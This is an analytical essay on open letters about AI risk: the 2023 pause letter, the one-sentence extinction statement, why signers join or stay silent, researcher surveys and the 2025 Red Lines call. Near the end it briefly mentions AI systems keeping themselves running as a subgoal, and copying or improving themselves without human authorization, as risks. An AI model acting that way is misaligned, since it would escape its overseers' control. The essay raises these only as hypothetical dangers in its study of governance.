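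Bill Gates doubted that a pause was feasible, telling Reuters in April 2023 that he did not understand who could stop or whether every country would agree to stop. He signed the extinction statement the following month. Some signers of the pause letter had similar doubts. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed it, thought a pause was unlikely, partly because companies did not trust one another to stop.

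The institute answered that the companies themselves would like to pause but felt pressure to keep up, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. This explains why companies might stay in a pause that everyone had joined, but not why any of them would go first. As a precedent, the institute cited biologists who halted some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms and then agreed on safety rules at the 1975 Asilomar conference. But those biologists were mostly academics and did not have billions of dollars at stake.

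At an MIT event in April, Sam Altman said the letter missed most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed. He too signed the much shorter statement in May, as Meyer reported.

Doubts about feasibility also kept other people quiet. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture and signed the pause letter, later wrote with his colleague Gabe about their many conversations on pauses. They found that too many people would have liked progress toward human-level AI to stop but thought it infeasible. These people feared that endorsing something extreme would make others take their more modest proposals less seriously, so they supported only what they thought was achievable.

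Other critics thought the letter was about the wrong risks. Its first footnote cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The four replied within days. They agreed with some of the recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, but thought talk of powerful digital minds distracted from the harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan titled their response "A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks".

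The institute replied that it cared about both kinds of harm. In its FAQs, it listed discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers among its concerns and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act. In the letter, the questions about propaganda and lost jobs come before the one about nonhuman minds that might replace us. This criticism has little to do with the length of the pause. But the threshold did put future harm ahead of present harm, because a ban on training anything above GPT-4 would do nothing about the harm GPT-4 and smaller models were already causing.

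### After the six months

The pause did not happen. On 30 May, just over two months after the letter, the Future of Life Institute (2023) wrote that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". Google announced that month that it was training a new model, Gemini, and in December it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. There was no agreed threshold, so nobody could say exactly when Google had passed it. In July, Musk launched his own AI company, xAI.

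Governments did more than companies. By the deadline of 22 September, the US Congress had held hearings and the EU had strengthened its draft AI Act. In *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave the letter "some credit" for the new attention to AI policy. But he told the institute that there had been a lot of talk and no new laws.

Over the next six months, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and the European Parliament passed the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute (2024) wrote that far more had happened in the year than it could have predicted.

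It is hard to know how much of this the letter caused. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and ChatGPT had made AI a political subject months before the letter. Biden's order and the final Act both set thresholds based on computation. The institute had proposed defining "more powerful than GPT-4" the same way, but researchers had suggested monitoring computation before that. Aguirre found that almost nothing had changed on liability. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

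The deadline was useful even though companies ignored it. It gave journalists a reason to return to the subject in September 2023 and a simple question to ask. In March 2024, Aguirre could say flatly that the companies "have not paused", which would have been much harder if the letter had only asked them to take more care.

The demand for a specific measure also led at least one company to disclose some of its plans. At the same MIT event in April, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. He was correcting a claim in an early draft of the letter, not promising to pause, but a general statement of concern would have been unlikely to bring out this information. His statement also supported the objection that six months might pass before some companies needed to stop anything.

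Other people tried to design a pause without a fixed length. By November 2023, Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who had led the survey of 50 safety practices, was describing one in Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023). Under his proposal, developers would pause when a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities and resume once they had dealt with the problem. This avoids guessing the right number of months, but it requires companies to agree on the tests and on what counts as failing.

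The word "pause" may have become a liability. The July 2026 petition by company employees used the term "pacing" AI development instead, and Mowshowitz listed the distinction between pacing and a "pause, slowdown or shutdown" among the choices that made the petition work.

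## Why did the May 2023 statement contain one sentence and no demand?

On 30 May 2023, ten weeks after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The signers did not ask anyone to stop, build or enact anything. Still, the organizers timed the release to coincide with a meeting in Sweden where American and European politicians expected to discuss AI regulation, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

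### Why the organizers left policy out

The idea came from David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at Cambridge. A month before the statement, he asked in *Facing AI extinction* (2023) why so few experts were speaking up. That spring the White House press secretary had laughed when a reporter asked about the worry that AI could kill everyone. Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had "initiated" the statement. He said extinction had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers had feared for their careers if they raised it. The Center for AI Safety wrote the text, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #9*.

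In the statement's preamble, the Center for AI Safety wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to remove this obstacle and "open up discussion". It also wanted to make experts' concern common knowledge. Neither aim requires a demand. Hinton's signature on a statement that uses the word "extinction" may reassure a researcher who is afraid to use the word at work, whether or not Hinton also supports a particular law.

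Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told The New York Times that the organizers left out policies to avoid "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", which he said "dilutes the message" (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). The organizers also wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks or what to do about them. Hendrycks told Meyer that people "might object to small details".

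Dilution affects readers, who will remember one point but not thirty, while objections to details affect potential signers. Under the strict clause model, a menu of thirty items would have put off nearly all potential signers. The organizers could have kept them by putting the menu in a separate paper, as the Future of Life Institute did with "Policymaking in the Pause". But if the statement and the paper had come out on the same day, journalists might have written about the menu.

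### The sentence, word by word

The statement called for "mitigating" the risk, which means reducing it by any amount and by any method. A company could say it was doing this by hiring safety researchers while it trained larger models, and a campaigner could say that only a ban would be enough. If the organizers had written "preventing" instead, the signers would at least have set a standard for success.

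The statement's boldest phrase, "the risk of extinction", implies that a risk exists but doesn't say how large it is, so someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 50% could both sign. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed even though he didn't believe that AI posed a risk of extinction. Two days later, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had paid more attention to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war than to the mention of extinction. He had taken the statement to mean "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He concluded that he should stop signing group statements.

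Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, objected to the words "from AI". They found the phrase ambiguous but thought it implied an AI system acting on its own. They argued that people using AI recklessly or maliciously could do the same harm much sooner. Hendrycks seems to have meant something broader. In an email to CBS, which Bova reported in Entrepreneur, he included bioweapons, misinformation and growing dependence on AI among the dangers.

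The signers said that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", but they did not call it the top priority or say what it should displace. Lazar and his coauthors thought "global priority" should be reserved for problems that are both important and urgent. They suspected that most signers expected runaway AI to require a scientific advance that nobody could predict, which would make it hard to call the problem urgent.

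"Alongside" could mean that the risks are equally grave, that they deserve equal effort or only that they belong on the same list. The Center for AI Safety used the first meaning in the headline of its press release, which put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". In the same release, Hendrycks used the second and asked for "the same level of effort" that the world had put into reducing nuclear risks. Schneier also had equal effort in mind, but he compared AI with pandemics and called spending as much on it "a really low bar".

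Pandemics and nuclear war were useful comparisons because governments already accept responsibility for both. Hendrycks said that few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19, so it was not too early to prepare for AI, and that countries had shown with nuclear weapons that they could cooperate. But few people expect a pandemic or a nuclear war to kill everyone, so the comparison made "extinction" sound milder, at least to Schneier. The organizers left out climate change, although climate scientists signed the statement. Including it would probably have tied the statement to an existing political dispute.

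DW pointed out that the signers did not say what the risks were, how severe they were, how to reduce them or who should do it. They also gave no timescale. Individual signers had their own answers, some of which conflicted. A week earlier, Altman and two colleagues had proposed an international agency for AI like the one that monitors nuclear energy, and Altman also supported government licenses for companies that make the largest models. Bengio wanted to temporarily forbid AI systems from pursuing goals in the real world. That rule would probably have covered the plugins OpenAI had just released, which let ChatGPT send emails and buy things online. Bengio and Altman could sign the same sentence partly because it contained no remedy.

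### Who signed this statement but not the pause letter

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the May statement, although none of them had signed the pause letter. This table groups some prominent people by which texts they signed in the spring of 2023.

| | Signed the May statement | Did not sign the May statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed the pause letter | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Connor Leahy, Emad Mostaque (Stability AI) | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak (Apple's cofounder) |
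| Did not sign the pause letter | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Dario and Daniela Amodei (Anthropic), Geoffrey Hinton, Kevin Scott (Microsoft) | Yann LeCun (Meta), Richard Sutton (an AI pioneer) |

Employees of AI companies also signed the statement. Roose reported that the organizers first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and that it then spread to several of the big companies. The Center for AI Safety's list from the day after publication includes at least 30 people from Google DeepMind and 15 from OpenAI, while the pause letter had few signatures from the leading companies. Nobody from Meta signed the May statement, as the center noted in its press release.

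The executives' signatures changed the news story because researchers had warned about extinction before, but now the people building the most advanced systems were warning about their own products. The New York Times put "Industry Leaders" in its headline. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed concern only in private, and said that even AI researchers wrongly believed there were just "a handful of doomers". Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei had also met President Biden that month, so they already had the attention of the officials the organizers wanted to reach. It is harder to tell whether the executives meant what they signed, since signing committed them to nothing.

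The organizers of the pause letter helped find signers for the much milder May statement. Brownell (2023) reports in *Doom, Inc* that Tegmark emailed people who had signed the letter in March, under the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". He wrote that it was essential to "mainstream and legitimize debate" about the most severe risks. One recipient, Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, had signed the pause letter because he worried about job losses and companies taking people's data. He declined to sign the May statement because he did not think it productive to dwell on extinction and, after COVID-19, found the comparison with pandemics manipulative.

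The organizers cut the text to one sentence, which removed the call for a pause that had put off Altman, but also the more ordinary worries that had attracted Brena. Sutton, who had refused to sign the pause letter, told Brownell that nobody had asked him to sign the May statement, presumably because his views were well known. The range of signatories therefore depends partly on whom the organizers approached.

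### Objections and replies

Many critics complained that the statement committed nobody to anything. Meyer thought the lack of detail was a big part of its appeal to AI executives, because it left their future options open. Lazar and colleagues argued that if the executives really thought current AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centers and hand everything over to governments. Lazar's group wanted less discussion of what to worry about and more of what to do. Hendrycks had answered such criticism in advance by saying he hoped the statement would inspire work on policies, which accepts the criticism and leaves the work to others. The statement also left officials unsure which rules the signers would tolerate. Altman, for example, had threatened shortly before signing to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's draft AI rules, and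 then partly backed down.

Others thought the statement made companies look responsible. Lazar and colleagues warned against people who hope to make money by handing out fire and also to "be trusted as the firefighters". They thought the regulations AI executives were proposing would entrench their own companies' power. Hendrycks's talk of a "coming-out" suggests that the executives were sincere, but they could still benefit from the rules they proposed. The center answered this criticism better in June, when it supported making companies legally liable for harm their AI systems cause. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had already called for such liability, which would cost the companies money. But the executives had not signed that proposal.

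Critics had also raised the objection about present harms after the pause letter. The linguist Emily Bender tweeted that people should worry about the harm corporations were doing in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the Terminator films. Some critics were close to the signers. Lajoie and Sridhar, who criticized the focus on a rogue superintelligence in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, both belong to Mila, the Montreal institute where Bengio worked.

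The center replied that it cared about existing harms as well as the risk of extinction. The statement's preamble opens with the "important and urgent risks" that people were already discussing, and the center said in its press release that addressing existing harms was crucial. A week later, it argued that some policies would help with both, such as legal liability for harms ranging from copyright infringement to helping someone make a chemical weapon. This is a good reply to the charge that the organizers did not care about existing harms, but the sentence that newspapers printed did not include it.

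Sutton had read several books about the danger and told Brownell, "I do not see an argument." A reader of the May statement alone could have made the same complaint, because the signers gave no reason to believe that AI could cause extinction. In June the Center for AI Safety published a long paper, "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks", to explain why AI is dangerous, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #11*. Signers of the May statement did not have to accept the paper's explanation.

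### From the sentence to policy

The Center for AI Safety's first list of policies, a single page from June 2023 titled *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, contains three proposals: legal liability, closer regulation of how companies develop general-purpose systems, and human oversight of automated systems. The center took the first two from AI Now and the third from the EU's draft AI Act. It chose them because they would address both present and future harms, and it hoped to build a broad coalition with researchers who worked on bias and fairness.

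The Center for AI Safety's later proposals were more divisive, and somebody could easily have signed the 2023 statement and opposed all of them. In 2024 the center's lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, cosponsored SB 1047, a California safety bill that split the people who had signed the statement. The Action Fund also promoted the center's 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy", which covers deterrence between countries, and called it "a call to action" in its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*. According to its *Joining the ASAP Coalition*, the Action Fund joined a coalition that aims to make American science ten times faster by 2030, and supported investment in AI and computing power as part of that.

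The Center for AI Safety considers the statement a success. In *AISN #28*, its review of 2023, the center wrote that the statement had put extinction risk "firmly within the Overton window". The term usually means the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without seeming extreme, but the center applied it to public discussion in general. It also wrote that the statement had significantly affected how leaders in the US and UK thought. Its evidence included a post by Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, who shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this".

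Some of the change came before the statement. In its June newsletter, the center contrasted the press secretary's laughter with a new White House research plan that mentioned existential risk. But on the day the statement came out, Lazar and colleagues noted that the prime minister's office and a White House strategy document had already mentioned extinction, so the statement cannot have caused either mention.

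In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety still had the same sentence and the same two aims on the statement's website, along with a link labeled "Take action". Krueger (2026) had gone further in January. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, he called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems and wrote that other measures would not reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

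## How can a statement that demands nothing change what people say in public?

Krueger thought many AI researchers worried about extinction but kept quiet because they feared for their careers. If he was right, the 2023 statement could change what people said without changing what anyone believed. A researcher deciding whether to mention extinction at work has to guess how colleagues will react, and a list of respected signatories can change that guess.

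### What people know about one another

A researcher may privately believe that AI could cause extinction, and that most of her colleagues agree, without the concern being common knowledge. That would require that everyone knows about it, knows that the others know, and so on. David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in his 1969 book *Convention*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*. He wanted to explain conventions such as driving on one side of the road. Each driver keeps to the right because she expects the others to, and they expect the same of her.

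The extra layers of knowledge can determine whether anybody speaks. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois summarize a 1999 model by the political scientist Michael Chwe, in which each person joins a revolt only if enough others will, and knows only how willing her own contacts are. Suppose Ann, Ben, Carla and Dev sit around a table in that order. Each will talk publicly about extinction only if sure that at least two of the others will too. Each has confided in the people on either side but not in the person opposite.

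Ann knows that Ben and Dev are willing, and two companions are enough for her. But Ben has never discussed this with Dev, so he can be sure of two companions only if Carla is willing, and Ann doesn't know whether she is. Ann therefore can't count on Ben, or on Dev for the same reason, so she stays quiet. The other three reason the same way, so nobody speaks even though all four know that enough people are willing. If they each tell the whole table that they are willing, they can all go ahead.

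In his 2001 book *Rational Ritual*, Chwe argued that weddings, inaugurations and political rallies create common knowledge, because the people there can see that everyone else is watching too. A published list of signatures has a similar effect, because each signer can read the other names and knows that the others can read hers.

### Why people hide a widespread opinion

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for what people do when social pressure leads them to express a preference in public that differs from their private one. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definition of a private preference as the one a person would express without that pressure. A researcher who fears extinction but laughs along when colleagues joke about killer robots is falsifying her preference. Kuran used the idea to explain why Communist governments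 in Eastern Europe collapsed so abruptly.

If most people hide the same opinion, they may each wrongly believe that most others reject it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. In 1968, for example, most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other white people supported racial segregation (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020, *Misperceived Social Norms*).

People can also falsify their preferences without any pluralistic ignorance. Everyone in a laboratory might know that everyone else is worried and still say nothing, because the director punishes anyone who brings it up. They would learn nothing new from a survey of the staff. A joint statement might still help, since the director would find it harder to punish forty people than one.

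### One missing person

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how little it can take to keep a group silent. Suppose each of 100 people will speak once a certain number of others have spoken, and call that number the person's threshold. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 speaks first, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to speak, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

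If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still speaks, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak, so the chain stops at one speaker. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, so the two groups are almost equally willing to speak. Yet the first seems unanimous, while the second seems to contain one person with an unusual view. An outsider who judged private opinion by public statements would badly misjudge the second group.

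An organizer can get the second group to speak publicly by collecting signatures privately and publishing them all at once. Each of the 100 signers then appears beside 99 others, which is enough for even the most cautious person. This works without persuading anyone or lowering anyone's threshold, because nobody has to be the second speaker.

However, the organizer has to reach a lot of people. Suppose she contacts only every other person in the original group, so that their thresholds are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 98. To publish two names, she needs two people who would each sign with only one other signer, but she has only the person with threshold 0. To publish ten, she needs ten people with thresholds of 9 or lower, but she has five, and every other list longer than one name falls short in the same way. This is a good reason for organizers to spend weeks gathering names before publication,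 as the Center for AI Safety did.

Signers must also trust that their names will stay private until the list is long enough. An accident like the early leak of the pause letter could expose a cautious signer before enough others have signed. Tegmark offers company employees the option of promising to sign if a certain number of colleagues do. This comes closest to Granovetter's model because it lets people state their thresholds.

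People care about who else has spoken as well as how many have. A graduate student might be willing to speak after fifty other students have, or after Geoffrey Hinton alone has. The Center for AI Safety approached Hinton and a few other prominent experts first, which probably made everyone after them easier to recruit.

### Why the text should be short and clear

Readers can't learn anything about a signer's opinion unless they know what she agreed to. That was difficult with the pause letter, which Moshe Vardi signed while disagreeing with almost every line. Someone who signs a single sentence has much less room to disagree with it. Newspapers can also print the whole sentence instead of summarizing it, so readers can assume that other readers saw the same words.

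A short text also gives people fewer reasons to refuse, as in the clause model. A participant in *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, recalled taking the same approach in a campaign to stop The New York Times from revealing the blogger Scott Alexander's real name. The organizers asked people to oppose unmasking a blogger whose career could suffer, and avoided asking them to endorse all his writing or join a bigger fight with the newspaper.

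Even short texts can be unclear, as Schneier's regrets about signing the 2023 statement show. When signers read a text differently, only the weakest claim they all accept can become common knowledge.

The 2023 statement also could not make support for a remedy common knowledge. From it, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis each knew that the other had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority. Neither learned whether the other's company would stop training larger models if his own did. Companies may have thresholds for pausing, just as researchers have thresholds for speaking, but a statement of concern doesn't reveal them.

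Governments might still act on such a concern. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that countries base their decisions on how harmful they think a loss of control would be, and that the expert warnings of 2023 made that harm seem greater. The paper concedes that greater concern among researchers and the public doesn't necessarily change policy, but cites Britain's summit that autumn and the institutions governments had built by 2025 as evidence that it did in this case. The order of events fits this account, although governments had other reasons to act.

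### Does correcting people's beliefs about others change what they do?

The best evidence that such a statement can change what people say in public comes from a study of Saudi men's views on women working. Bursztyn and colleagues recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, and grouped them into sessions of 30 men from the same area. The average participant knew half of the others in the room. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid the men for accurate guesses about how many others in their session had agreed, and about three-quarters of them guessed too low.

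The researchers told a random half of the men the true number. Every man then chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had heard the true number, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of those who had not. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated the support around them.

When the researchers phoned three to five months later, 16% of the wives of informed men had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. Six percent had been to an interview, compared with 1% of the other wives. The study was too small to show whether more of the wives of informed men had found work.

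In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by phone from home and doing the same job in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It told some of them that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the mall job from 18% to 33%.

The Saudi results support the idea that people act differently when they learn that others agree with them. They don't show that full common knowledge is necessary, since the researchers informed only half of the men in the first experiment. Those men learned how many others agreed, but they didn't see a list of names. Support for working women was in fact widespread. If it had been rare, learning the true number might have discouraged the men who privately supported it.

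Experiments on climate change come closer to testing an expert statement, because they tell people what scientists think rather than what their neighbors think. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) tested messages on 10,527 people online. Telling people that scientists agree humans are changing the climate reduced misperceptions of that agreement by 0.47 standard deviations. It raised people's own belief in climate change by at most 0.10 and their worry by 0.05. It did not directly increase support for public action. If warnings about AI work the same way, a statement will change what people think experts believe much more than it changes what people themselves believe or want governments to do.

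Consensus messages also affect how people see the experts. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), an American experiment with 2,545 people, looked at what such messages imply about climate scientists as well as the climate. This could also matter for AI, where some of the experts run the companies they are warning about.

Few researchers have directly tested whether expert agreement about AI risk changes people's views. In 2024 the research group AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans in four rounds and reported the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or something close to it, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated again. In the main round, 65% of answers did not change, 20% rose and 15% fell. The argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising estimates,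 behind even a control argument that claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

One good explanation, suggested by a reader, is that some participants may have lowered their estimates toward a figure in the expert argument. The argument gave 5% as an example of the chance experts assign to extinction, but participants' estimates already averaged 24%. The 2023 statement avoids this problem because it contains no number. AI Impacts called its poll "small and scrappy". The music argument beat several serious ones, which suggests that much of the movement was random.

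Two more recent studies address the question less directly. *How scientific consensus messaging promotes public support* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific agreement on AI increased support for AI research by making people perceive more agreement among scientists. The experiments measured enthusiasm for research rather than concern about risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard book event on AI risk. Their median estimate of the risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70%, and 96% agreed afterward that the risk should be a global priority. But they had chosen to attend, and they heard a talk and a debate, so their answers provide little evidence about the effect of a list of signatories.

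A sentence that reassures nervous researchers may also fail to move the wider public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilize them, in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children had the most. This matters less to organizers who first want to get experts talking to one another.

### Were AI researchers silent before 2023?

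Krueger, Tegmark and Hendrycks, who organized or promoted the 2023 texts, all thought that many worried people had kept quiet. Their accounts fit the reason Müller and Bostrom (2016) gave in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* for surveying experts in 2012 and 2013. Some people were worried about superintelligent AI while others ignored the subject or treated it as science fiction, so Müller and Bostrom wanted to find out what experts really believed.

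All of these people had an interest in the subject, so a survey by researchers with no campaign to promote is a useful check. A year before the statement, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing, the field behind chatbots. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports answers from 327 active researchers, about 5% of those eligible. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed commented that they would have accepted a milder comparison.

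Worry about catastrophe was therefore fairly common before the statement, but it was not a hidden majority view, at least in this field. Pluralistic ignorance strictly requires a majority, but people in a large minority can also keep quiet because they think very few others agree with them.

Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict their peers' answers, as Bursztyn's group did. Some predictions were far off. Respondents expected 47% to agree that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. Their predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, were fairly accurate. They expected a roughly even split on whether AGI should be a significant priority for the field, and 58% agreed that it should. Researchers evidently knew that many colleagues took AGI seriously,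 although they could still have misjudged how many feared a catastrophe.

The best-known signers mostly described a change of mind. Hinton told The New York Times in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Bengio also came to expect human-level AI much sooner than before. Hinton did wait until he had left Google to speak freely, but if he had published his opinion in 2019, it would have been much less alarming.

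So the statement probably helped some people voice concerns they had kept quiet. It gave cover to people like Krueger, who had been worried for years, and it got company executives to put their names to a concern that, according to Hendrycks, some had expressed only in private. It probably also publicized the opinions of people like Hinton, whose opinions were new.

### Does a list of signers exaggerate agreement?

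A list of signers leaves out everyone who declined or never heard of the statement, so readers can't tell what share of experts the signers represent. To find participants for the survey in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) identified 165,226 people who had written papers in AI-related fields since 2020. A thousand signers from that group would be about 0.6% of it.

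O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and give a false picture of what researchers think. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 AI researchers to take a survey, and analyzed 4,260 responses. Only 3.4% of answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" mentioned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for other misuse and 8.8% for misinformation. Overall, 87% of respondents said AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Karanam, a member of the team, called the results "a clear corrective to the media hype" in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

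Other surveys seem to contradict this. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the median researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or more across several wordings of the question. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some AI researchers said this survey was biased toward alarm, and O'Donovan's group thinks asking for probabilities hides how uncertain people are.

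| Survey | Respondents | Question, in brief | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 327 | Could AI decisions plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war? | 36% yes |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | How likely is extinction or something similar? | Median 5%, or 10% in one wording |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 | What one thing worries you most? | 3.4% existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control |
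| Field, published 2025 | 111 | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 78% yes |

The answers differ mainly because the questions differ. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. They could also think the benefits of AI outweigh the risks and sign the 2023 statement without contradicting themselves. The surveys don't refute the statement, which calls extinction risk *a* priority, but they do refute the impression that most AI researchers were most worried about extinction, at least in 2024. People can also agree with a general concern without knowing the arguments for it. Only 21% of the experts Field surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", one of the main arguments for expecting a loss of control. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals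 would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running.

The Center for AI Safety was careful not to claim a majority, and its preamble refers only to a "growing number" of experts and public figures who share the concern. But few people who saw the headlines will have read the preamble. A misleading impression could also silence people on the other side. In Kuran's theory, people feel pressure to conform to whichever opinion seems to dominate, so a researcher who finds talk of extinction absurd might keep quiet once the most famous people in her field have endorsed it.

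An anonymous survey avoids much of this distortion because it counts the people who disagree. It can also create common knowledge. Michael and colleagues wrote that their survey let researchers know that they all knew AGI was controversial. But the survey doesn't name its respondents, so a researcher who is nervous about raising the subject at work can't point to a respected colleague among them.

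## Can a statement ask for an agreement without saying what it should contain?

A list of respected names can make a danger easier to discuss, but somebody still has to decide what to do about it. Two later groups of signers tried to start that work without choosing the policy themselves. In September 2025, the signers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on limits for AI but left the choice of limits to them. In July 2026, the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development but did not describe the tools.

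### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) started the call with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, according to the launch post, *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*. They released it on 22 September 2025, as national leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly.

The text has fewer than 200 words, and more than half of them describe the danger. The signers warn that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and worsen risks ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment. They add that many experts expect people to find it increasingly hard to keep meaningful control. They urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to ensure the lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

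The call's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), defines red lines as prohibitions on things too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The examples include uses of AI, such as mass surveillance or letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons, and things AI systems can do, such as copying or significantly improving themselves without human authorization. But the organizers say the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific line, and that scientists and diplomats will have to work out the definitions.

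Governments could therefore have complied in very different ways. They could have signed a treaty that only kept AI out of nuclear launch decisions, a principle the American and Chinese presidents had already accepted in 2024. Or they could have signed one that banned self-improving AI, which several leading companies were working to develop. A former president could sign the call with either treaty in mind.

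The deadline was much more precise. The organizers chose 2026 because they thought waiting would leave less room to act, and they cited a forecast that AI systems would probably be able to spread across the internet on their own by 2027. But while the signers asked for an enforced agreement by the end of 2026, the organizers hoped that by then either a UN resolution would invite negotiations or willing governments would launch them with a joint statement. Like the six-month pause, the deadline was probably more useful for creating urgency than as a prediction.

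### Why the organizers did not choose the lines

After the launch, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs CeSIA and was one of the lead organizers, told critics on the forum LessWrong that putting a specific red line in the text would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". He had observed earlier that many more people agree on the risks of AI than on the solutions.

Another reason he gave for leaving the lines out was that even the core team was too unsure how to word them. He thought some of the wordings they considered would have done more harm than good. So they might have left the lines out even if everyone had been willing to sign.

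The team hesitated for a long time over the word "extinction", then dropped it because it would have kept most heads of state and organizations from signing. They wrote about losing "meaningful human control" instead. Segerie argued that a loss of control would come before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction, and advisers had told the team that policymakers found it more concrete. The work took far longer than some of his colleagues expected; they had thought they could finish within ten days of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Segerie had been less optimistic, but wrote that even he "was off by an order of magnitude".

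The result was a broad list of signatories. More than 200 people had signed at launch, and the website later listed over 300 people and more than 90 organizations. They include Turing Award winner Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, the Chinese AI company Z.ai, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Transformer pointed out that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

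One critic, who writes on LessWrong as habryka, replied that the central question was what the lines are. He expected confusion and conflict later, when signers discovered that they had agreed to different things. He also doubted that there was any obvious place to draw a line on self-replication, for example, because AI systems get better at it gradually.

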